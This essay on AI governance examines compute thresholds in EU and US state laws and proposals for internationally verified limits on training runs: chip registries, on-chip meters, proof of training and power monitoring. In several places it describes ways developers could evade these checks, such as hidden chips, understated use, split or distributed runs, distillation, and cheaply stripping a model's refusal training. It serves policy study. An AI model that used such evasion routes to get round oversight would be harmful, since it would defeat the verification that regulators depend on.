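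Fine-tuning can change what a model will do at very little cost. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

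The Commission reasons that only a large modification is likely to change a model's capabilities or risks significantly. This makes sense for a bank that adapts a model to answer its customers, and a much lower threshold would cover many such firms. The reasoning does not hold for someone who removes a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, because that takes far less compute and may increase the risk more.

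Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, causes a similar problem because the smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability without much training compute of its own. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act has no such clause. The EU guidelines count the original model's compute towards a distilled version, as Technology's Legal Edge notes. But a company that distils a rival's model through its public website may not know how much compute the rival used.

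Developers can also improve results by using more compute when the model runs. A program that asks a model to attempt a hard problem 100 times and picks the best answer uses about 100 times as much compute as a single attempt. The training compute stays the same, so the extra compute does not count toward any of the laws' thresholds.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training, where extra compute was then producing larger gains. A threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had more chips, so GPT-5 may be an exception to the usual trend of stronger models using more compute. Even so, a regulator comparing two models cannot safely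 assume that the model trained with more compute is the more capable one.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Better algorithms will reduce the compute needed, and the table shows how much it would take after two years at three estimates of the yearly gain. The last column gives the number of chips needed to complete the training in 90 days, if each runs at a full 10^15 FLOP a second. Today that would be about 12,900 chips.

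| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the estimate | Cost after two years (FLOP) | Time until the cost falls below 10^25 | Chips for a 90-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | 1,400 |
| 6 times | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months | 360 |
| 16 times | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months | 50 |

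At any of these rates, the model would fall below the American threshold almost immediately. At the two faster rates, it would also fall below the EU's main threshold well within two years. In the last case, a small company could train it. Real chips do not reach their top speed, so the chip counts should be two or three times higher, but this does not change the conclusions much.

The estimates are uncertain, partly because they measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range was five to fourteen months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The higher estimates are for more recent models and depend on scores in standard tests, which developers can raise by training for the tests. Some recent gains also come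 from training on the output of stronger models, so a developer without access to one might improve more slowly.

None of these studies measured how quickly the compute needed to train a model with a particular dangerous skill falls. If a model's ability to help make a pathogen depends on general reasoning, that compute may fall at about the average rate as algorithms improve, but it may not if the ability depends on rare data.

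Defenders of thresholds can reply that the leading developers use the same improved methods and also spend more each year. Their newest models will therefore usually stay above the threshold, and regulators will see a new capability when it first appears. This is a good reply if regulators need an early look, but it does not address later, cheaper copies of the capability. California's legislature acknowledged this, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

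Growth in spending also makes a fixed threshold cover too many models. If the compute used to train notable models doubles every six months, as Sastry and colleagues found, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers ordinary commercial ones, while the capabilities that first justified the rule become available below the threshold.

### Raising, lowering or replacing the numbers

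The right change depends on the threshold's purpose. Legislators would have to raise it to keep identifying the most advanced models. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues' recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. At the growth rate just described, this tenfold increase would offset about 20 months of growth in leading models' training compute.

To keep covering models with a particular dangerous capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, and many more companies would have to comply. The EU already has a lower threshold for lighter duties. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, can generate language or images, and can do a wide range of tasks. Even at the sixteenfold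 rate, the model in the table would be above that threshold after two years. Its provider would have to supply documents and a summary of its training data, but would not have to assess catastrophic risks.

The European Commission has the most freedom to change its thresholds. Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs it to amend them when technical progress makes this necessary, although the European Parliament or the member states can block a change. The Act sets no formula or timetable for amendments, and the compute threshold in the text was still 10^25 floating-point operations as of 27 July 2026.

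In the American states, only the legislature can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's and Illinois's agencies must include any proposed changes in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029. Congress could override the state thresholds, and California's act gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

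Other researchers would replace the fixed threshold. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also considered a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to catch only about 14 to 16 models a year. Such a rule would stay selective without new legislation. But a developer could not be sure before training whether the rule would apply, because that would depend on its rivals' secret projects. The rule would also stop covering older models as newer ones grew larger, even though the older models were no safer than before.

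Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law should apply to companies instead of individual models, for example based on how much they spend on AI research. This would cover a company's methods and internal work even if its best model used little training compute. New York has moved partly toward this approach. Its original RAISE Act defined a large developer by its spending on compute, and the amendment replaced this with California's test of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

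Revenue is easier to check than compute, because companies already keep audited accounts, but it has little to do with danger. A new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and keep its revenue below $500 million. It would still have to publish a report on the model and report incidents, but the fines in California's and New York's laws for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

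## Proposals for an internationally verified limit on training compute

The American and European laws on training compute rely on developers' self-reported figures, which would do little to reassure a rival government. Researchers have therefore designed agreements under which states would accept a rule on large training runs and check each other's compliance. No state has signed one, so the case for and against them rests mostly on arguments and calculations.

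### Declaring every large run

In August 2026 War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, published a design for such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, every training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covered. Failing to do either would be a breach. The article does not propose a figure for the threshold.

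Under this agreement, a country could train a model of any size as long as the other country knew about it. Each government would learn of its rival's very large training runs while they were under way, rather than when the rival announced a finished model. The article calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but both sides could accept it and keep developing AI.

Each country would pass a law requiring its AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, run jointly by the two governments, would receive a narrow set of records of chip use. Its staff would compare these with chip inventories and other monitoring. If they found discrepancies, they could request *managed access*, a visit on terms that let the host protect its secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach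 and what the consequences would be.

If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a Chinese company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 would tell its government, which would declare the run to the secretariat. If the inventory showed 60,000 chips at the company's data centre but the company's records accounted for the work of only 40,000, the secretariat would ask how the other 20,000 had been used, and might ask to visit if the answer was unsatisfactory.

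Neither government would sign unless it valued warning of the other's training runs more than secrecy about its own. According to the article, this is plausible if both expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. If a large lead in AI gave lasting dominance, the country in front would lose by announcing its runs, and only the one behind would welcome the rule. Verification would not resolve that conflict of interest. The article also acknowledges that a real agreement would need cooperation from other countries, since some of them host chips and cloud services that a violator could use.

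### Stricter and looser designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP. Members would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how they are used. People could keep using today's AI applications.

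The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Like the research restrictions Barnett proposes, this ban would keep better algorithms from undermining a limit on training, but inspectors cannot count knowledge as they can count chips. According to the draft, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but progress in AI is likely to weaken it.

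*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the chips. Its "pause button" would combine a worldwide chip registry, quotas on chip production and hardware that stops a training run when it reaches a fixed number of operations. Chips would also need a licence that the authorities renewed periodically. In a version that Ansari describes, a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires.

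Al Ramiah and colleagues mention starting points of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, figures that regulators have already used. They would have an expert panel revise the limit. If a new model trained with less compute matched an older one on a broad set of tests, the panel would have grounds to lower the limit. The panel would use the tests to adjust the limit, not to judge whether a particular model is safe, so the tests would not have to detect every danger. However, the panel could respond only after someone had built the more efficient model.

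*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, proposes a looser measure that companies could start without a treaty. AI companies would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Governments or companies could then agree on a rule, such as a 10 per cent cap on the share used for AI research, and know whether a company was following it.

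Lifland argues that almost any rule to slow AI down needs this accounting, even one that does not mention compute. A company might promise not to use a new model internally for three months, for example, and then use it on computers the auditors did not know about. Hidden compute can also let a company exceed a percentage cap undetected. If auditors see 500,000 chips and confirm that 50,000 of them do AI research, the company seems to be at a 10 per cent limit. If it has 50,000 more chips elsewhere, all doing research, the true share is about 18 per cent.

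He also objects to rules that only delay large training runs. Researchers would keep improving algorithms while they waited, and could make a sudden jump when the authorities approved the next run. Rivals could meanwhile steal the unused improvements. The same objection applies to the declaration rule, which would also leave research unrestricted. Lifland rates his confidence in the proposal as "medium".

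Martin and Kelly (2026) also say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the development and release of leading models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

A September 2026 proposal by American and Chinese security experts has a more limited aim, although news reports compared it with nuclear safeguards. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote it as members of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that they want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, and that they want a military hotline for AI incidents. These measures concern how armed forces use AI, and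 the article mentions no limit on training. Neither government has publicly endorsed the ideas.

### How many chips a large run needs

A limit of 10^26 FLOP only helps inspectors if they can translate it into things they can look for. Take chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP a second that reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Each then performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. The run needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

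or about 2.9 million chip-days. Spread over 100 days, that is about 29,000 chips.

Fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time. The table also gives the electricity supply each cluster needs, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Chips | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^25 FLOP | Electricity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 3 | 140 |
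| 29,000 | 100 | 10 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 29 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 965 | 96 | 4 |

Chips differ in speed, so inspectors would have to measure total computing capacity rather than count chips. About 7,200 chips that were four times as fast would also finish the run in 100 days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates two tasks in verifying a limit. Inspectors must confirm that operators used their declared chips as they said. They must also confirm that nobody has a large undeclared set of chips or is using a known data centre for undeclared work.

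### Counting the chips

A *chip registry* would give each advanced chip an identity and record who holds it from manufacture to destruction. Ansari rates such a registry as achievable in the near term, with engineering effort but no basic research. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, so registrars could record most new chips as they left the factory. Engineers would still need a secure way to identify each chip, perhaps by small differences in the hardware.

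The registry would start out incomplete, because companies have already sold millions of chips. Each government would have to declare its existing stock, and neither could be sure that the other's list was complete. If a country had a million chips and the registry missed 3 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP about every 96 days. By one published estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in two years, about fifteen times the number needed for such a run. China would have to admit to those chips or leave them off its list.

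China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Ansari notes that the approach depends on a few companies making the most advanced chips, and that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. Satellite images and electricity figures could reveal a new chip factory but not how many good chips it produced.

### Watching the sites

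A cluster of 29,000 chips would draw about 41 megawatts continuously for more than three months. The electricity company would notice such a customer, and infrared images could show the waste heat. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as usable now for finding large sites. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Training BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

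Electricity use does not show what a data centre is computing, because a climate simulation and a training run can draw similar power. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake one for the other. Researchers have had more success by adding data on network traffic and the chips' processor and memory use. One set of programs recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. If that accuracy held in a country that ran 1,000 large computing jobs a year, inspectors would have about 50 misidentified jobs to sort out.

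Also, the programs achieved that accuracy on computers whose owners were not trying to hide anything. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested the programs against operators who disguise training as other work.

### Measuring use inside the chip

Operators could cheat at a declared site by understating how hard the chips were working. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips with a combined top speed of 10^20 FLOP a second, and its operator reports that they ran at 30 per cent of that speed when they ran at 40 per cent. The unreported computation is 10^19 FLOP a second, enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. All the chips are still at the site, and the electricity bill looks ordinary because chips also draw power while they wait for data.

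With *on-chip metering*, a chip would count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data exchanged with other chips, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's software can access them. Ansari compares three designs for a meter that a treaty could rely on.

The cheapest design adapts the existing counters. It might suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but Ansari thinks it is the weakest choice against a determined cheat. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which lets part of the chip work only while it has permission. Its designer, James Petrie, estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once engineers add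 protection against attackers who read secrets from the chip's power use.

For international checks, Ansari prefers a design in which a separate processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors everything that passes in and out. Opening the case would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The extra processor might slow the chip down, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

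A government laboratory could cut open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips, one at a time, is economically implausible. The meter therefore only has to leave evidence when someone breaks it, much as the IAEA's seals do. Secretly altering the design before manufacture would be a greater danger, because every chip in the batch would have the same flaw.

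### Proving what a run was

Inspectors cannot tell from a count of operations what the operations were for. *Proof of training* would let them check that a developer trained its declared model in the way it said. Developers already save copies of the weights at intervals. In the method that Ansari traces to Jia and colleagues, the developer also logs which data it used between each copy and the next. An inspector takes one saved copy, repeats the training on the logged data and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

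Inspectors could check a developer's record of a training run by repeating only a small part of the run. Suppose the record has 10,000 segments and the developer has invented 2 per cent of them to cover time spent on another model. Inspectors would need to repeat about 114 segments, chosen at random, to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would take roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over 1 per cent of the original computation. A cluster of 1,000 chips that both sides trusted could do it in about a month.

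Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, adapted the idea for treaties. Software on each chip would regularly compute and store a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for them. Undeclared work on a declared chip would leave a fingerprint that no record accounted for. Shavit says that secure and efficient versions of the protocol still need to be developed. The method also works only if inspectors know that the chip exists.

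### Six layers, and when they could be ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines such methods into six layers, each of which might eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own. One layer relies on security features inside the chips. A second uses external taps that copy the data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Technicians could fit some of these devices to chips already in use. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

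The methods that rely on people could start soonest, since a whistleblower needs no new equipment. How well they would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are, and a government can threaten its own scientists. The paper also suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach, so that other governments could act without proving that a hidden run had taken place.

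The paper found a plausible way to overcome every practical obstacle it identified, using published work and 18 expert interviews. This is evidence that no known obstacle is fatal, but the paper did not test these methods. It expects that cheats will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms show where the gaps are. The table gives the ones that matter most for an agreement between states.

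| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' usage records, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, visits by inspectors |
| Near term, needing engineering work | Chip registry, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needing research, with no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, chips that prove what they have run, remote switch-off |
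| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments have approved it with cryptographic keys |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If firms started at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Even at the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 70 by mid-2032.

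Some proposals assume a much faster timetable. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes one called Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree to declare their compute and then pause training by 2029. The pause would have to rely on the methods in the first two rows of the table and on devices fitted to existing chips. That may be enough if the pause covers only very large clusters, because those are the clusters inspectors and satellites can find.

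### A significant quantity for compute

The IAEA can plan its inspections because it has decided how much missing plutonium matters and how soon it needs to know. No one has agreed on equivalent figures for compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closest, setting the scale for its own methods at thousands of chips running for several months. At the speeds assumed above, 3,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. On that basis, the significant quantity for compute would be about 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's law.

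A quantity in FLOP has to specify a time period, because a small cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough. Inspectors could more usefully define it as a number of unaccounted-for chips, such as 29,000 for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but that number would still assume a 100-day run. A cheater who trained over a year would need only about 7,900 chips.

The detection time follows from the same arithmetic. The IAEA bases its detection time for nuclear material on how long a state needs to turn the material into bomb parts. The equivalent for AI is how long the hidden chips need to finish the training run. With 29,000 hidden chips, the run would take 100 days. If inspectors aimed to find such a cluster within 30 days, and visits, arguments and decisions took another 60, the other government would have ten days left to act before the run finished. With 100,000 chips, the run would finish before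 the 30-day target.

However, larger hidden clusters are easier to find. The cluster that finishes in 29 days needs as much electricity as a small city, while one small enough to hide in a factory building would take years to finish. Inspectors would have to look hardest for the dangerous sites in between, which have a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of chips.

A cheating developer might also spread training across several sites. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One project's computers exchanged results only every 38 minutes, so their network traffic did not look like normal training. Ansari adds that a developer could have presented BLOOM's training, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the leading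 models. If they can, a rule based on large sites will miss more and more of the training it was meant to cover.

### Better checks reveal more secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to be able to visit, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

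War on the Rocks uses the episode to explain the main obstacle to limits on compute, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses an enemy could exploit later. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work share a building. Missile silos stand alone, and states can count them by satellite. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and it may be in a factory full of commercial secrets.

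An AI cluster is as easy to see from outside as a missile silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine from inside as a fermenter's, because the same chips may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency. To check one training run, an inspector might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The inspector's government could also use this information to learn how fast the other country can mobilise its computers, which sites do secret work and how its best laboratory trains models.

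Better technology can both ease and worsen the conflict between verification and secrecy. Satellites and automatic analysis let a government learn more without sending anyone into a building, but the same analysis can extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when the other side handed it over. Monthly totals of compute would reveal when a laboratory starts and finishes its experiments. Combined with job advertisements, power use and chip purchases, they might reveal when its next model was due. Each government would also have to consider what its rival could work out from stored data years later, using the AI available then.

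Less frequent reports would reveal less about a laboratory's work, but the rival would lose its warning of a large training run. With a report every three months, a laboratory with 100,000 chips could start and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP between two reports. With weekly reports, the rival would know about the run within days, but it would also have a running record of the laboratory's work. The United States and China would have to agree on a frequency between these two, a kind of compromise that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach in 1963.

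### Proposed remedies

The article's own remedy is *filterability*, the principle that the equipment should separate the information needed to verify the treaty from everything else, so that neither side has to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. The inspected country should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. In the simplest version, a sealed device would report only whether a site had exceeded its declared compute. According to the article, nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government.

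Other proposals describe parts of such a system. Engineers from both countries could build every device from fully published designs and examine it before installation. Inspectors could repeat samples of a training run on a small cluster that both sides guarded, so that the weights and data never reached either side's own computers. Some chips, including the H100, can already run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement about it. This works for one chip at a time, but a frontier run uses thousands, and attackers have repeatedly broken into similar protected areas on ordinary processors.

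Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are in conflict, so better design can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful because it expects several independent methods to make up for each other's weaknesses. The disagreement depends on whether a device's signal can tell an inspector enough without revealing anything useful to a spy. Engineers could learn a good deal about this by building such devices and paying rivals to attack them, as the paper recommends.

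Remote switches raise a different objection. If chips stopped working when a licence expired, whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's industry, whereas the IAEA cannot switch off a reactor. Most advanced chips come from American companies, so other governments would see the switches as an American weapon. Some researchers propose requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve each use of the switch, but no one has worked out the details.

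### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are now talking about AI, though not about limits on compute. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a channel through which each government would warn the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips and chipmaking machines were not part of the proposed talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

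Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month and agreed on the talks. The White House said the group would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI in general "superintelligence", or SI.

In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The incident channel comes closest to the declaration rule, since both are meant to prevent surprise. But each government would decide what to report, and would report it only after something had gone wrong.

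A warning channel also works only if the other side answers. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials refused American calls on an existing military hotline in February 2023, while a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that Chinese officials will not talk until their leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. A declaration made before a training run begins would avoid some of this delay, because officials could prepare it outside a crisis.

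Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. That week Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

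Specialists disagree about whether the talks should aim higher. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want officials and technical experts to exchange good practice on cyber threats, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating a deal or discussing export controls. They argue that a modest exchange can survive the rivalry between the two countries. ChinaTalk finds that former American negotiators with China expect far less than the AI safety researchers who propose a pause. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, by Sun at Tsinghua University, lists verification problems and a lack of trust among the obstacles to deeper cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons.

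Talks are easier to hold when they leave out chips, but a compute agreement would have to begin with chips. China would be asked to declare all its advanced chips, some of which may have arrived illegally, to the American government, which is trying to keep such chips from it. The United States would have to open its own companies' data centres to Chinese officials. Chinese diplomats already argue that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, so China would probably want to negotiate the export controls before it agreed to count its chips.

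## How the three inputs compare

An input is easy to control if nobody can make the product without it, few suppliers sell it, and inspectors can count it, find it and see what its owner does with it. Control is also easier if the input stays in the product, because limiting the input then limits the product too. The table compares chemical precursors, fissile material and compute on these points.

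| Question | Chemical precursors | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it indispensable? | For most nerve and blister agents, but not for chlorine | Yes, for every nuclear weapon | For training a leading model, but not for copying one |
| Can something else replace it? | Often, through other chemicals or other routes | Only uranium for plutonium, or the reverse | Partly, through better algorithms, distillation or older chips |
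| Who supplies it? | Thousands of factories in about 80 states | A few states, though others have built their own plants | One company makes most of the best chips, and China is building up its own industry |
| Can inspectors count it? | By weight, but only roughly in bulk trade | By weight, within measurement error | They can count chips, but need the operator's help to count use |
| Can outsiders detect it without consent? | Rarely | Sometimes, but they have missed enrichment plants | They can find large data centres, but cannot see what runs there |
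| Can inspectors tell lawful from unlawful use? | By purpose and quantity | Mostly by whether the state declared it | Only by the size of a run, if a rule sets a limit |
| Does it remain in the finished product? | Production uses it up | Yes | No |

### Need, supply and detection

Every nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, and Iraq worked on both. Chemical weapons have no such common ingredient. Syrian forces, for example, needed no precursor for their chlorine attacks because they dropped the industrial gas unaltered.

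Compute is less replaceable than any one chemical precursor and more replaceable than plutonium. Nobody can train a neural network without compute, but a developer short of chips can run fewer of them for longer, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by roughly nine-tenths every couple of years. A better bomb design can save some plutonium, but not at that rate.

Of the three inputs, compute has the most concentrated supply. Sastry and colleagues cite a count that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their licensing, while some steps in making a leading AI chip have only one manufacturer. Concentrated supply helps control only until buyers can make the input themselves. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all built plants to produce fissile material at home, and China, which has a far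 larger industry than any of them, is trying to do the same with chips.

Large training runs are also easier to notice than uranium enrichment. The small centrifuge plant that Marvin Miller described could make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium in about a year on less than 100 kilowatts. A cluster able to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days draws about 41 megawatts, more than 400 times as much. But Sastry and colleagues point out that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so detectors at a port cannot pick them up. An owner might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

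It is much harder to tell what a cluster is for. Klyman and Piliero think this is easier with nuclear technology, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. The distinction between civilian and military material is less sharp than they suggest. States have declared hundreds of tonnes of separated plutonium as civilian, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty set no limit on how far Iran could enrich uranium. Still, undeclared weapon-grade uranium has very few innocent explanations, whereas an undeclared AI model may be a chatbot.

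*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have not yet produced evidence that experts generally accept as conclusive. Counting chips or operations meets the standard for a physical measurement, but it measures how much computing the machines did, not whether the result is dangerous.

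### What remains after production

Uranium stays in the bomb it is built into. By the IAEA's planning figure, each bomb takes 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so a limit on the material limits the arsenal. Governments can also recover the material from a dismantled weapon and put it under inspection.

The reaction uses up the precursor by turning it into the agent, and each tonne of agent takes the same amount of precursor. Inspectors who find precursor missing can therefore estimate the most agent that anyone could have made from it.

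Unlike the inputs to chemical and nuclear weapons, training compute is needed only for the first copy of a model. When a training run ends, the developer has a file of weights and can use the chips for other work. The run may have taken 10^26 FLOP, but copying the weights takes only a file transfer. A limit on training compute can restrict which models developers create, but not how many copies exist.

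An inventory of chips also reveals less than an inventory of plutonium. If someone takes plutonium from a store, the next inventory should come up short, but after a forbidden training run, inspectors would find every chip still in its rack. They would have to look for missing hours of use instead. Inspectors can still find a can of plutonium they overlooked earlier, but they cannot go back and measure computation that no meter recorded. The only physical trace of the run might be the weights, which the developer can move elsewhere.

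Sastry and colleagues recognise this mismatch. They compare chips to centrifuges rather than to uranium, because chips do the processing, and data centres to enrichment plants. At an enrichment plant, however, the IAEA can measure the uranium that goes in and comes out as well as inspect the machines. A training run takes in data and produces weights, and people can copy both. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on the machines, much as they would when searching for a secret enrichment plant in Iran without knowing how many centrifuges the country has made.

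The chemical controls closest to a rule on compute are those on equipment, such as the Convention's limits on the size of reaction vessels and the Australia Group's licences for corrosion-resistant reactors. These controls supplement rules on the chemicals themselves and a ban on chemical weapons. A compute rule would have to work without any equivalent of the rules on chemicals and, at present, without an equivalent ban.

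### Running a model also takes chips

Defenders of compute controls can reply that weights are useless until someone runs them, which also takes chips. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work was inference, meaning the running of trained models. On this view, stolen weights without chips are like a bomb design without uranium.

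How far the reply holds depends on how many copies someone wants to run. At about two operations per weight, a model with 500 billion weights needs about 10^12 FLOP for each token of output. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second can therefore produce at most 400 tokens a second. If each user receives ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, one chip can serve at most 40 users at once.

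| Users at the same moment | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7, to hold the weights in memory |
| 1,000 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 |

The first row assumes one byte per weight and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, as on an H100. The other rows count only the chips needed for arithmetic. Real systems may need several times as many chips, because chips spend time waiting for data, or fewer, because some models use only part of their weights for each token. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips.

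A company that serves a million people at once, or a government that wants a million automated workers, therefore needs nearly as many chips as the 29,000 that would train such a model in 100 days. Chip controls would restrain both even if the weights leaked. But a thousand copies, working day and night, would need only about 25 chips, which fit in four ordinary AI servers. No national chip count is accurate enough to show that 25 chips were missing.

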